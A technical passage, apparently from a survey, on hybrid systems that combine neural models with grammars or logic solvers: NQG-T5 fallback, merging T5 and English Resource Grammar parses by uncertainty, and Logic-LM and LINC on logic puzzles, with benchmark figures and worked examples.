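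Augmentation also shrinks the grammar's accuracy lead on covered questions, which a fallback depends on. On the TMCD split, the augmented model is more accurate than the grammar on these questions, so consulting the grammar first would lower the model's accuracy by about 1.6 points, according to the gain formula. On the length split, the grammar is still more accurate, and consulting it first would add about 2.3 points. Augmentation and fallback can be combined, but most of the benefit comes from augmentation.

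Accuracy depends on the quality of the sampled examples. When Qiu and colleagues chose rules at random instead of using CSL's learned probabilities, accuracy on GeoQuery's length split fell from 67.8 to 51.5 percent, about the same as the fallback. They also tried GECA, an older augmentation method that swaps text fragments found in similar contexts. GECA can produce wrong examples, and it lowered T5's accuracy on the new TMCD splits from 69.2 to 66.5 percent. In a fallback hybrid, a bad rule affects only the inputs that match it, whereas bad training examples can affect the model's answers to other inputs. A fallback also works when the user can't retrain the neural model.

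### Larger models

The grammar still helped when Shaw and colleagues replaced T5-Base with the larger, 3-billion-parameter T5. The hybrid's gains on GeoQuery were 0.5 points on the standard split, 1.9 on template, 14.6 on length and 2.5 on TMCD, each slightly larger than with T5-Base.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) tested a much wider range of model sizes. They fine-tuned T5 models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters and two versions of PaLM, a Google language model, with 8 and 62 billion. Accuracy on GeoQuery's length split stayed between 36.7 and 44.2 percent and did not rise steadily with model size. Larger models made fewer syntax errors but were more prone to some kinds of overfitting. In 72 percent of its mistakes on one TMCD split, the 11-billion-parameter T5 replaced the correct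 sequence of three symbols with one more common in the training data.

The method of adapting the models to the task mattered as much as the models' size. In prompt tuning, the model's parameters stay fixed and training adjusts only a short series of input vectors. With this method, the largest T5 averaged 81.2 percent on the three TMCD splits, compared with 67.6 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 74.9 percent for augmented T5-Base. But prompt tuning hardly helped with longer queries, where the same model scored 41.5 percent.

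In-context learning puts solved examples in the prompt and changes no parameters. With this method, PaLM's accuracy on the length split rose from 28.8 percent at 8 billion parameters to 57.9 percent at 540 billion. The largest PaLM did better than NQG-T5, which scored 53.9 percent on the same test questions, but worse than augmented T5-Base, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters. These are single runs, and the study doesn't separate covered from uncovered questions, so the gain from adding a grammar to these models is unknown.

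### Parsers with built-in structure

Other researchers have built parsers that assemble meanings from parts but don't use a neural fallback. Most of the evidence comes from COGS, the synthetic dataset of sentences and meaning representations. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) counts 18 of the 21 test categories in COGS as lexical, meaning they put known words into known sentence structures. Only three test new structures. Two nest phrases or clauses more deeply than in training. The third attaches a phrase such as "on the table" to the subject of a sentence, after training examples that attach such phrases only to objects.

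Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022) compared results on these categories in *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*. General sequence-to-sequence models, the family that includes T5, got none of the subject-phrase sentences right and at most 39 percent on either kind of nesting. LeAR, a parser that builds meanings step by step, scored 93 percent on the subject-phrase sentences and at least 99 percent on both kinds of nesting. The AM parser, which predicts a piece of meaning for each word and then combines the pieces by fixed rules, scored 78 percent and at least 99 percent, respectively. Overall accuracy hides much of this difference because the three structural categories make up only a seventh of the test. BART, a pretrained sequence-to-sequence model, scored 83 percent overall.

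On COGS, NQG-T5 also gets one of its better results outside SCAN. Qiu and colleagues report 97.9 percent for the hybrid and 89.8 percent for T5-Base, even though NQG's grammar can derive only 64.9 percent of the test examples. These scores imply that T5 did worse on the sentences NQG covers (at most about 88 percent) than on the rest (at least about 94 percent), the reverse of the pattern on GeoQuery. This is probably because T5 finds deep nesting hard, while NQG can handle it by applying small rules repeatedly, and because T5 has less trouble with the verbs with three participants that NQG's rules can't express.

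SLOG, a newer test, keeps the COGS training data but has 17 categories of new structures. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) presents a system that learns from data the rules for combining words. It scored 67.3 percent, close to the AM parser's 70.8. T5 scored 40.6 percent and LLaMA, a language model from Meta, scored 40.1. These comparison scores come from the original 2023 study of SLOG. On clauses nested five to twelve deep in the middle of a sentence, Wei's system scored 100 percent and both language models scored zero. But T5 answered 98.5 percent of questions about the direct object of verbs like "give" correctly, while Wei's system answered none correctly.

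These complementary strengths could suit a fallback hybrid if the structured parser abstained in the right places. When Wei divided two of the mixed categories into finer grammatical patterns, the parser was either right on every example of a pattern or wrong on every one. But it doesn't detect the patterns it will fail on, so it answers them anyway. If it abstained on the four categories where it scores zero and passed them to T5, overall accuracy would rise from 67.3 to about 74.6 percent, judging from the published category scores. Most of that increase would come from the direct-object questions.

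### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent small language models still struggle with longer outputs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. On SCAN's length split, Llama scored 11.9 percent and Qwen 18.4, compared with 14.4 for the much smaller T5-Base. Fu and Liu then used reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for the correctness of whole outputs, and the best scores rose to 23.4 and 22.7 percent.

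The failed outputs were often nearly right. Compared position by position, Llama's best version matched an average of 92 percent of the correct action pattern, but exact match requires every action to be correct. Extra attempts helped little after reinforcement learning, since ten samples per command produced a correct answer for only about 24 percent of commands. NQG's 21 rules solve this split completely, so a hybrid with either model would gain more than 75 points.

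Fu and Liu's best scores on GeoQuery after reinforcement learning were 77.9 percent on a template split and 46.2 percent on a length split. They used a different version of the data than Shaw and colleagues did, so these scores don't show how much NQG would add.

Other neural designs can close the gap on SCAN. MIRAGE, described in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), scored 99.6 percent after training on randomly generated grammars instead of SCAN examples, though it receives a library of SCAN's rule patterns at test time. In the same study, ordinary Transformers trained directly on SCAN failed on longer commands and new templates.

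The gap that NQG-T5 exploited therefore remains for small models fine-tuned on short examples and tested on longer ones. The 2025 and 2026 studies did not test the largest current models, which can work out rules from examples, write a parser and run it before they answer. Low scores from 8-billion-parameter models are weak evidence about what the largest models can do, and none of these studies measured whether adding a grammar would still help those larger models.

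## The English Resource Grammar: choosing between parsers part by part

NQG-T5 takes the whole parse of each query from one parser or the other. This is crude when outputs are large, because a parse can be wrong in one place and right everywhere else. *Towards Collaborative Neural-Symbolic Graph Semantic Parsing via Uncertainty* (Lin, Liu and Shang, May 2022) combined T5 with a parser that uses the English Resource Grammar (ERG), a large hand-written grammar of English. Their follow-up that December, *Neural-Symbolic Inference for Robust Autoregressive Graph Parsing via Compositional Uncertainty Quantification*, chose between the two parsers separately for each part of the output. The ERG parser returns a parse for almost every sentence but is less accurate than T5 on ordinary text, so a fallback hybrid of the two does worse than T5 alone. The grammar still helps if the system uses it only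 where T5 is unsure.

### What the grammar produces

NQG's grammar comes from training examples, whereas linguists have been writing the ERG by hand since the early 1990s. The May study used ERG 1214, which has 210 syntactic rules and a lexicon of 38,000 words, according to *Measuring Implemented Grammar Evolution* (Flickinger, 2018). Each lexicon entry specifies how its word combines with others. A program called ACE applies the grammar to a sentence and returns the highest-ranked analysis.

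The output is a graph of the sentence's meaning. For "The drug was introduced in West Germany this year", the graph has a node `_introduce_v_to` for the verb and a node `_drug_n_1` for the noun. An edge labelled ARG2 from the verb node to the noun node marks the drug as the thing introduced. Other nodes don't stand for words, such as `parg_d`, which records that the sentence is passive, and `compound`, which joins "West" to "Germany". Unlike a GeoQuery query, the graph isn't tied to any database or subject.

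### Why some sentences get no parse

The grammar did badly in an early test on varied text. Baldwin, Bender and colleagues, in *Road-testing the English Resource Grammar over the British National Corpus*, ran the 2003 version on 20,000 sentences and fragments of written British English. Its lexicon contained all the words in only 32 percent of them. It parsed 57 percent of that group, and 83 percent of the parsed ones had a correct analysis. The grammar therefore produced a correct analysis for about 15 percent of the original sample.

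Baldwin and colleagues then diagnosed the failures in which every word was in the grammar's dictionary. Missing dictionary information caused 40 percent of them. Usually the dictionary listed the word but not the required use. For example, it might list "table" as a noun but not as a verb. A fifth of these dictionary gaps were missing multiword expressions such as "take off" or "off screen", whose parts don't combine by the ordinary rules. Missing sentence constructions caused another 39 percent of the failures.

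The grammar grew a great deal over the next decade and gained a way to guess at unknown words. Flickinger reports the coverage of ERG 1214 on eight text collections. "Verified" means that an annotator found the intended analysis among the parser's 500 top-ranked analyses.

| Text | Words per sentence | Parsed (%) | Verified (%) | Verified, as share of parsed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay on open-source software | 22 | 92 | 79 | 85 |
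| Wikipedia | 18 | 92 | 80 | 87 |
| Brown corpus (mixed prose) | 18 | 94 | 83 | 88 |
| Wall Street Journal | 21 | 96 | 88 | 91 |
| Scheduling dialogues | 7 | 96 | 92 | 95 |
| Norwegian tourism | 14 | 98 | 92 | 95 |
| English learners' sentences | 12 | 96 | 94 | 97 |
| Customer emails | 9 | 97 | 95 | 96 |

The last column gives an upper limit on how often ACE's first choice is entirely right. On Wall Street Journal text that limit is 91 percent, which is below NQG's precision on GeoQuery's standard test. The actual rate must be lower, because the right analysis is often among the 500 but not ranked first.

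Multiword expressions also show why coverage is hard to raise without losing precision. ERG 1214 had no general rule for compounds that begin with a plural, so "systems analyst" needed its own dictionary entry. The 2018 version added one, which improved coverage but made the grammar accept ungrammatical phrases such as "flowers garden". By 2024 the grammar parsed 95.9 percent of one section of the Wall Street Journal, according to *Implementing a theory at scale* (Flickinger, 2024). It still failed on about a quarter of the sentences with 41 to 50 words, and it had no analysis for "I gave $10 to Kim and $5 to Pat".

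### T5 against ACE on newspaper text

For the May study, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on DeepBank, a set of Wall Street Journal sentences with ERG graphs. T5 produces text, so they wrote each graph as a string with nested brackets. They also gave the grammar's fixed labels their own tokens, so T5 did not have to spell them out. The new tokens alone raised the score from 92.57 to 96.54.

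The score is SMATCH, which searches for the one-to-one pairing of nodes that gives the most agreement between the predicted and reference graphs, then computes an F1 score that penalises both missing and surplus elements. A score of 96 therefore means that nearly all the graph elements are correct, not that 96 percent of the sentences are entirely correct.

| System | SMATCH on DeepBank |
|---|---|
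| ACE alone, on the sentences it parsed | 90.94 |
| ACE first, T5 if ACE returns nothing | 91.30 |
| T5 alone | 96.54 |
| T5 with guidance from ACE | 97.01 |

The second row is a fallback hybrid modeled on NQG-T5, and it scores 5.24 points lower than T5 alone. The loss follows from the gain formula. ACE's coverage is close to 1, so the hybrid rarely uses T5, and ACE is worse than T5 on the sentences it covers.

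ACE's true score is in some dispute. *A Comparative Analysis of Knowledge-Intensive and Data-Intensive Semantic Parsers* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2019) puts it only 0.45 points behind a neural parser that scored 95.05. Lin and colleagues say the higher figures for ACE, which go back to a 2017 paper, cannot be reproduced. Even with the older figure, T5 would lead by about two points, and the fallback would still lower T5's score.

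The parsers' ranking sometimes reverses on rare structures. ARG3 edges, which mark a verb's third participant, make up only 1.94 percent of the training set. The figures below show the percentage correct.

| Structure | Test cases | ACE | T5 | T5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds | 2,266 | 80.6 | 90.5 | 90.4 |
| One participant shared by several nodes | 2,343 | 77.3 | 87.9 | 88.4 |
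| Arguments of nouns | 394 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| Third participant, ordinary verbs | 195 | 85.6 | 83.1 | 84.6 |
| Third participant, verbs like "look up" | 122 | 87.9 | 86.8 | 88.1 |

ACE's advantage here is real but small, at about five cases out of 195 for ordinary verbs. These results alone would not justify keeping a hand-written grammar. A better reason to keep one comes from text outside the newspaper domain.

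### Choosing among complete graphs

The May study uses ACE to help choose among T5's own candidates. T5 generates its five most probable graphs, and the system gives each candidate y a score:

R(y) = α·log p(y) + (1 − α)·SMATCH(y, y₀)/λ

Here p(y) is T5's probability for the candidate, y₀ is ACE's graph and λ is a constant, set to 0.1. The candidate with the highest score wins. (The published formula has a minus sign before the first term, which would reward improbable graphs. The version here follows the accompanying explanation.) The weight α depends on T5's uncertainty about the sentence, H:

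α = 1 / (1 + exp((H − b)/T))

When H is well below b, α is close to 1 and the choice is based on T5's probabilities. As H rises well above b, α falls close to 0 and the candidate most like ACE's graph is chosen. T sets how abruptly α changes. Lin and colleagues measure uncertainty by comparing the probabilities of T5's top two candidates, and a narrow margin means high uncertainty.

Suppose candidate A has a log probability of −0.5 under T5 and a SMATCH of 0.90 with ACE's graph, while candidate B has −0.8 and 0.96. With α = 0.9, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.24, so A, the candidate with the higher T5 probability, is selected. With α = 0.2, A scores 7.10 and B scores 7.52, so B is selected.

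This method removed about 14 percent of T5's remaining error on DeepBank, but it can only return one of T5's five candidate graphs. If ACE gets an edge right and all five candidates get it wrong, the method can't correct the mistake.

### Choosing node by node

The December study removes this limit by making the choice for individual nodes and edges. It needs a separate confidence for each one, and T5 supplies only probabilities for successive tokens of the string. *On Compositional Uncertainty Quantification for Seq2seq Graph Parsing* (2023) sets out a way to convert them, which Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval-Augmented Parsing for Complex Graphs by Exploiting Structure and Uncertainty*, summarise as:

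p(G | x) = Π p(v | pa(v), x)

The product runs over every node and edge v in the graph G for the sentence x, and pa(v) stands for v's parents, the elements v depends on. A node can therefore have a low probability even if the rest of the graph is nearly certain.

A small example from the same paper can show how the combination works. For the customer's sentence "You send me the wrong camcorder", the neural parser, which was GPT-3.5 here rather than T5, produced a graph that replaced "camcorder" with the label `generic_entity`, losing the word. The table applies the weight α to some of the graph's elements, using −ln p as the measure of uncertainty and the December study's settings, T = 0.1 and b = 0.25. With these settings, α falls below one half when p is below about 0.78.

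| Element | Probability | Weight on neural version (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Node `_send_v_1` | 0.992 | 0.92 |
| Node `_wrong_a` | 0.954 | 0.88 |
| Node `_the_q` | 0.854 | 0.72 |
| Node `generic_entity` | 0.427 | 0.00 |
| Edge from "wrong" to the item (ARG1) | 0.322 | 0.00 |
| Edge from "the" to the item (BV) | 0.945 | 0.87 |
| Edge from "send" to the item (ARG2) | 0.999 | 0.92 |

Suppose ACE's graph has `_camcorder_n_1` in the same position, also with an ARG1 edge from "wrong". To merge the two graphs, the system must first work out which nodes correspond. Here the two nodes match because each represents both the thing sent and the thing that is wrong. ACE's label then replaces `generic_entity`, and ACE's graph confirms the doubtful edge. The neural parser's other edges stay in place and now lead to the camcorder node.

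Suppose that ACE had also confused the camcorder with the person receiving it. Switching to ACE's whole graph would fix the label but add this mistake. The part-by-part method keeps the neural parser's edges for "send" because their probabilities are above 0.99.

The gain formula also works when it counts parts instead of inputs, at least for a simple measure such as the share of elements that are correct. The gain is the share of elements taken from ACE, multiplied by the difference between ACE's accuracy and T5's on those elements. ACE can be less accurate overall and still help, provided that the system uses it mainly where T5 is wrong. Unlike NQG-T5, this system uses the neural parser's confidence to decide which elements to take from ACE.

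ACE's own graph always follows from a complete analysis of the sentence, but a merged graph may not. If the two parsers analyze an ambiguous sentence differently, the merged graph may combine parts of both analyses.

### Results outside the newspaper domain

In the December study, Lin and colleagues tested the combination on the usual newspaper text and on seven collections from other domains, including customer emails. Across all eight, its SMATCH error was 35.26 percent lower than the neural parser's and 35.60 percent lower than the symbolic parser's. In key categories of rare constructions, it was 14 percentage points more accurate than the neural parser.

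Those two reductions are almost identical, so the two parsers must have had almost the same aggregate error. On DeepBank, T5's error was less than half of ACE's. If the gap was similar on the newspaper text in the December study, ACE must have had lower average error across the other seven collections. This supports the grammar's robustness more strongly than the handful of ARG3 edges does.

A whole-output switch would have gained little from that robustness. ACE parses most sentences, so the switch would return mostly ACE's graphs, which were about as good overall as T5's. This is an estimate, because Lin and colleagues tested such a switch only on newspaper text.

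### Whether T5's confidence can be trusted

The method fails when T5 is confidently wrong, because the system then doesn't use ACE's correct version. Even on familiar text, the choice of confidence measure matters. In the May study, Lin and colleagues sorted the DeepBank test sentences by confidence and found that the margin between the top two candidates tracked SMATCH closely. A better-known measure, based on entropy, tracked SMATCH poorly, and using it lowered the combined score from 97.01 to 96.70. They suspect that entropy does worse because T5 tends to give short outputs high probabilities even when they are incomplete.

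The December results are evidence that confidence remains informative under shift. If two parsers have equal error, choosing at random between their versions of each part would not reduce the error on average. The system removed over a third of the error, so it must have picked the better version much more often than chance.

The 2023 work on node and edge confidence provides more direct evidence, from three parsing tasks and ten domains. In one experiment, the parser could send a limited number of subgraphs to a person for correction. Sending the least confident ones reduced error by an average of 30 percent compared with a random selection, and came within 0.33 points of choosing subgraphs with knowledge of the actual mistakes. Calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, reflected distribution shift better when measured on nodes and edges than on whole outputs. So the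 confidence scores probably become less reliable in new domains, even if they still rank likely mistakes usefully. A fixed setting such as b = 0.25 depends on the scores' values as well as their ranking.

Lin, Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's low-probability nodes and edges were also more often wrong. This wasn't a clean test of shift because the prompts contained solved examples. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme's *Calibrated Interpretation* found that calibration varied across models and datasets, which is a reason to check it again for each new parser.

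### Sentences without a symbolic parse

When the grammar yields no parse, the hybrid has only T5's graph and must use it even where T5 is unsure. In the May study, ACE failed on slightly more than 1 percent of the test sentences, and its score of 90.94 excludes them. The December study reports ACE's results both over all sentences and over only those with a valid parse.

Failures would be more common in ordinary use than in these tests. Annotators chose the reference graphs from the grammar's own analyses, so the treebank includes only sentences that the grammar could analyse correctly. With ERG 1214, that excluded 12 percent of the Wall Street Journal sentences and 20 percent of those from Wikipedia. The grammar produces either no graph or a wrong one for these sentences, and a benchmark built from the treebank cannot measure how often the combination would then replace a correct part of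 T5's graph with a wrong one.

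## Logic-LM: a logic solver first, written reasoning second

The ERG parser depends on a grammar that linguists have been writing for decades. A large language model can translate English into a formal notation after seeing a few examples, though the translation may be wrong. *LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) uses this ability in a fallback hybrid for logic puzzles. The language model translates a puzzle into formulas, and a solver, a program that draws conclusions by fixed rules, computes the answer. If the solver can't run the formulas, the same language model answers by chain-of-thought, writing out its reasoning in ordinary language first. The translation and the solver together are the precise system, and chain-of-thought is the general model.

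### From puzzle to formulas to answer

One of Pan and colleagues' examples concerns Karen and her Netflix habits. The question is whether "Black Mirror" is popular, and the possible answers are true, false and uncertain. GPT-4 first lists the predicates it will use, such as `Popular(x)` for "x is popular", and then writes a formula for each premise. Three of them matter here:

| Premise, in brief | Formula |
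|---|---|
| Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show | `∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ Popular(x) → BingeWatch(karen, x))` |
| She downloads the Netflix shows she binge-watches, and no others | `∀x (NetflixShow(x) ∧ BingeWatch(karen, x) ↔ Download(karen, x))` |
| "Black Mirror" is a Netflix show that she does not download | `NetflixShow(blackMirror) ∧ ¬Download(karen, blackMirror)` |

The symbol ∀x means "for every x", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", → means "implies" and ↔ means "exactly when". The answer does not depend on the other two premises, which are about "Stranger Things" and about Karen sharing shows with Lisa.

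The formulas then go to Prover9, an automated theorem prover. "Black Mirror" is a Netflix show that Karen doesn't download, so by the second formula she doesn't binge-watch it. By the first formula, she would binge-watch it if it were popular, so it isn't popular and the system answers "false". In general, the answer is "true" if the conclusion follows from the premises, "false" if its negation follows, and "uncertain" if neither does.

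The formulas run, so Logic-LM never uses chain-of-thought. However, they are not quite faithful to the English, because the second formula implies that everything Karen downloads is a Netflix show. If the puzzle had mentioned that she downloaded a podcast, Prover9 would have derived that the podcast was a Netflix show. The flaw does no harm in this puzzle, but Prover9 could not have detected it because it has no access to the English text.

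Researchers usually describe such systems with two measures, as *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) notes. The executable rate is the share of puzzles whose formulas the solver can run, and accuracy when executed is the share of those puzzles that it gets right. In a fallback hybrid, these are the solver's coverage and precision. "Uncertain" counts as an answer, so a puzzle is still covered when the prover finds no proof either way. Logic-LM abstains only when an error in the formulas stops the solver.

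### The GPT-4 results of 2023

Pan and colleagues tested the system on five sets of puzzles, with a solver suited to each.

| Dataset | Puzzles | Possible answers | Solver | Test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | Five-step deductions about invented creatures such as "jompuses" | 2 | Pyke | 500 |
| ProofWriter | Generated facts and rules about people and animals, up to five steps | 3 | Pyke | 600 |
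| FOLIO | Expert-written puzzles in natural English | 3 | Prover9 | 204 |
| LogicalDeduction | Putting objects in order from a few clues | 3, 5 or 7 | python-constraint | 300 |
| AR-LSAT | Analytical questions from the US law school admission test | 5 | Z3 | 230 |

The results below are for GPT-4 and are now mainly of historical interest. All figures are percentages, except the gain, which is in percentage points. The last column is an estimate from the gain formula.

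| Dataset | Coverage | Precision | Hybrid | Chain-of-thought | Gain | Chain-of-thought on covered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 100.0 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 98.8 | −15.6 | 99 |
| ProofWriter | 99.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 68.1 | 11.6 | 68 |
| FOLIO | 79.9 | 80.4 | 78.9 | 70.6 | 8.3 | 70 |
| LogicalDeduction | 100.0 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 75.2 | 12.4 | 75 |
| AR-LSAT | 32.6 | 60.0 | 43.0 | 35.1 | 8.0 | 36 |

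FOLIO has only 204 puzzles, so the percentages can be converted back into counts. The formulas ran on 163 puzzles, and the solver got 131 of those right. Chain-of-thought got 30 of the remaining 41 right, for a total of 161. Chain-of-thought alone got 144 of the 204 right, so it must have been right on 114 of the 163 that the solver answered. The solver therefore added 17 correct answers, or 8.3 percentage points.

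The gain on AR-LSAT was almost the same, but for a different reason. The solver ran on only a third of the questions and was right on 60 percent of those, so it was not very precise. But chain-of-thought was right on about 36 percent of the same questions, and a lead of about 24 points on a third of the test raises overall accuracy by 8 points.

On both datasets, chain-of-thought did about as well on covered puzzles as on uncovered ones (70 and 73 percent on FOLIO, 36 and 35 on AR-LSAT). On GeoQuery, by contrast, the questions that NQG could parse were also much easier for T5. Whether GPT-4 writes a formula with correct syntax seems to have little to do with how hard the puzzle is to reason through. Simply comparing the solver's precision with chain-of-thought's overall accuracy therefore predicts these gains fairly well, although it was badly misleading for NQG-T5.

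On the other three datasets, the formulas ran on at least 99 percent of the puzzles, so the fallback was rarely used. The hybrid's score was essentially the solver's, whether that was better than chain-of-thought or much worse.

### Formulas that run but are wrong

PrOntoQA shows the risk most clearly. GPT-4's formulas ran on all 500 puzzles, so Logic-LM never fell back on chain-of-thought. It got 84 answers wrong, while chain-of-thought alone got only about six wrong.

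The older GPT-3.5 had nearly the same precision on PrOntoQA, at 84.9 percent, yet the hybrid gained 2 points with it because GPT-3.5 scored only 83.0 percent by chain-of-thought, while GPT-4 scored 98.8. The same language model serves as translator and fallback, so a better model can improve both parts. Here, GPT-4 improved only the fallback, so the solver, which had helped slightly with GPT-3.5, lowered the score substantially with GPT-4.

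A single reversed symbol can produce a wrong answer without triggering the fallback. In one LogicalDeduction puzzle, Dan finishes second in a golf tournament, above Eve. GPT-4 numbered the places from 1 for first to 5 for last, then wrote `Dan > Eve`, which puts Dan in a later place than Eve. The solver accepted this and put Eve first, when she should have been third. In a FOLIO puzzle about restaurants, by contrast, GPT-4 wrote `Rating(subway, y) ∧ y > 9`, a mistake that can trigger the fallback because the formula isn't valid in the required notation.

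A successful parse by NQG is much better evidence of a right answer than a formula that runs in Prover9, because NQG's grammar has to account for every word of the question. Running in Prover9 shows only that the formula's syntax is valid. The formula may leave out half of the English sentence, and Prover9 will still return an answer.

### How the prover's mistakes differ from written reasoning

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system built in the same year and examines its mistakes more closely. LINC asks the language model for ten translations of each puzzle, runs them through Prover9 and takes the most common answer. It has no fallback. On 182 FOLIO puzzles, GPT-4 scored 72.5 percent with LINC and 75.3 percent with chain-of-thought, a difference that was not statistically significant.

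LINC and chain-of-thought had similar totals but made different kinds of mistakes. When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for chain-of-thought. But it found only 60 percent of the puzzles with a true or false answer, while chain-of-thought found 75 percent. LINC answered "uncertain" on 57 percent of all puzzles, compared with 41 percent for chain-of-thought.

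Olausson and colleagues attribute this to information that is often lost in translation. In one puzzle, the premises state that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read "Walden". GPT-4's formulas did not include the fact that Harry is a person, so Prover9 could not conclude that he gained knowledge. In another puzzle, one predicate, `NaziGermanPolitician`, stood for a man's party, nationality and profession, and Prover9 could not infer from it that he was German. Translations often omit information like this but rarely add false information, so the prover fails to find proofs more often than it finds false ones.

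Chain-of-thought makes more mistakes in reasoning. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that there was no evidence that platypuses are reptiles and then answered "false" instead of "uncertain". In another, it was told that students with an F1 visa must apply for a work permit and that Mike must apply for a work permit, and it concluded that Mike has an F1 visa. It also failed on puzzles that needed complicated reasoning.

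As a result, the two methods often failed on different puzzles. LINC alone was right on 24, chain-of-thought alone was right on 29, and both were wrong on 21. Of the 21 that both got wrong, 16 were ambiguous or faulty. Choosing the better method for each puzzle would have given a score of 88.5 percent.

A fallback triggered by errors could have captured almost none of this. GPT-4's individual translations had syntax errors 13 percent of the time, but LINC made ten attempts per puzzle, and only 2 percent of its final predictions ended in an error instead of an answer. Sending those puzzles to chain-of-thought could not have raised LINC's score above 75 percent. Treating "uncertain" as an abstention would be more promising, because the prover would then answer 41 percent of the puzzles with 93 percent precision. Olausson and colleagues did not test this.

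Their results are also relevant to the claim that a precise system helps most under distribution shift. The prompts for both datasets used the same eight FOLIO examples. FOLIO puzzles have about five premises each, while those in the ProofWriter sample have about 19, so the ProofWriter problems were much larger than the examples in the prompt. On ProofWriter, GPT-4 scored 98.3 percent with LINC, 26 points more than with chain-of-thought. ProofWriter's short, generated sentences are also easier to translate into logic, which could account for some of the difference.

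Comparing puzzles within ProofWriter removes most of that doubt, because the sentence style stays the same. Chain-of-thought became less accurate as the required proof grew longer, while GPT-4 with LINC stayed close to perfect. Pan and colleagues found the same trend with Logic-LM, whose lead over chain-of-thought grew from 7.1 percent on puzzles that needed no inference to 39.4 percent on those that needed the most. A longer proof gives the solver more work but makes each sentence only slightly harder to translate.

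### Raising the executable rate

Pan and colleagues also tried to repair formulas that don't run. In self-refinement, the language model receives its faulty formulas, the solver's error message and some examples of common mistakes, and tries again. On FOLIO, this raised GPT-4's coverage from 79.9 to 85.8 percent, while precision fell from 80.4 to 79.9 percent.

These figures imply that 12 more puzzles ran and that the solver got about nine of them right. Chain-of-thought had been right on 73 percent of the puzzles that didn't run at first, which would also give about nine out of 12. The repairs therefore seem to have replaced the fallback's answers with others that were about as accurate. They were more useful on AR-LSAT, where coverage rose from 32.6 to 39.8 percent and precision fell from 60.0 to 58.8 percent. Slightly more than half of the new answers were right, compared with about 35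 percent for the fallback.

Error messages help fix a translation's syntax but don't show whether its meaning is right. When Pan and colleagues allowed up to three rounds of repair on FOLIO, the executable rate kept rising, but the hybrid's accuracy levelled off. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports a similar result for newer models translating material from a logic textbook. Letting the models work as agents and try repeatedly raised the share of translations that compiled but not the share that were correct. Most of the incorrect translations that compiled had the right form but a different meaning from the original.

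Putra, Basuki and colleagues (2026), in *NL2Logic*, nearly eliminated syntax errors. Their system has a language model break each sentence clause by clause into a tree of logical parts. Ordinary code then converts the tree into formulas, so the model never has to write the solver's notation. They replaced Logic-LM's original translator with this one and tested 13 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The executable rate, which had ranged from 1 to 94 percent, rose to about 99 percent for every model on both FOLIO and ProofWriter.

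Accuracy on the problems that executed also rose, but on FOLIO it reached only 26 to 41 percent, depending on the model, when guessing among the three answers would give about 33 percent. On ProofWriter, some models did much better, reaching up to 91 percent. One typical mistake is to translate "Alice is not a student and does not like coffee" as "not (Alice is a student and likes coffee)". This formula is syntactically valid but too weak, since it would also be true if Alice were a student who disliked coffee. Because the system translates each sentence separately, it may also turn "father" and "parent" into two unrelated predicates, which the solver then can't connect.

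For a fallback hybrid, such a translator can be worse than one that often fails. At 99 percent coverage, the fallback answers only one puzzle in a hundred, so the best of these hybrids could score at most about 42 percent on FOLIO. Any general model that scored higher than that alone would do better without the solver. Putra and colleagues compare their translator with other translators but not with chain-of-thought, so the gain for these models is unknown.

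### The choice of solver

The choice of solver affects both coverage and precision, partly because each solver requires its own notation. *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs* (Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi, 2024) compared Prover9, Z3 and Pyke on the same puzzles with four language models. The study used no fallback or repair, so precision is overall accuracy divided by the executable rate. The figures below are percentages for GPT-4o. The ProofWriter puzzles are those that allow "unknown" as an answer.

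| Solver | FOLIO coverage | FOLIO precision | ProofWriter coverage | ProofWriter precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover9 | 84.0 | 79 | 97.3 | 98 |
| Z3 | 40.0 | 90 | 75.0 | 99 |
| Pyke | – | – | 99.8 | 79 |

Pyke couldn't be used for FOLIO because it has no built-in way to express "either A or B but not both". On ProofWriter, Pyke ran almost every translation and got a fifth of the answers wrong. Pan and colleagues got nearly the same result with GPT-4 and Pyke, at 99.0 percent coverage and 79.6 percent precision. Prover9 scored much better, which suggests that many of Logic-LM's mistakes on ProofWriter came from Pyke, or from translating into its notation, rather than from GPT-4's understanding of the puzzles.

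On FOLIO, Prover9 alone solves 66.5 percent of the puzzles, while Z3 alone solves 36.0 percent. In a hybrid, the better choice depends on the fallback. If the fallback is equally accurate on whatever either solver leaves to it, the two hybrids tie when that accuracy is about 69 percent. With a weaker fallback, Prover9 is the better choice because it answers more puzzles. With a fallback that is right 80 percent of the time, the hybrid would score about 79 percent with Prover9 and 84 percent with Z3, because Z3's answers are more reliable, though fewer.

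Coverage can also change when the language model changes. Lam and colleagues tried to repeat an earlier experiment in which 99 percent of GPT-3.5's translations for Z3 had run. Only 20 percent ran for them, because the current version of the model kept leaving out a closing bracket. A fallback limits the resulting damage, but anyone who looks only at the hybrid's overall accuracy may miss the change.

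### Logic-LM with newer models

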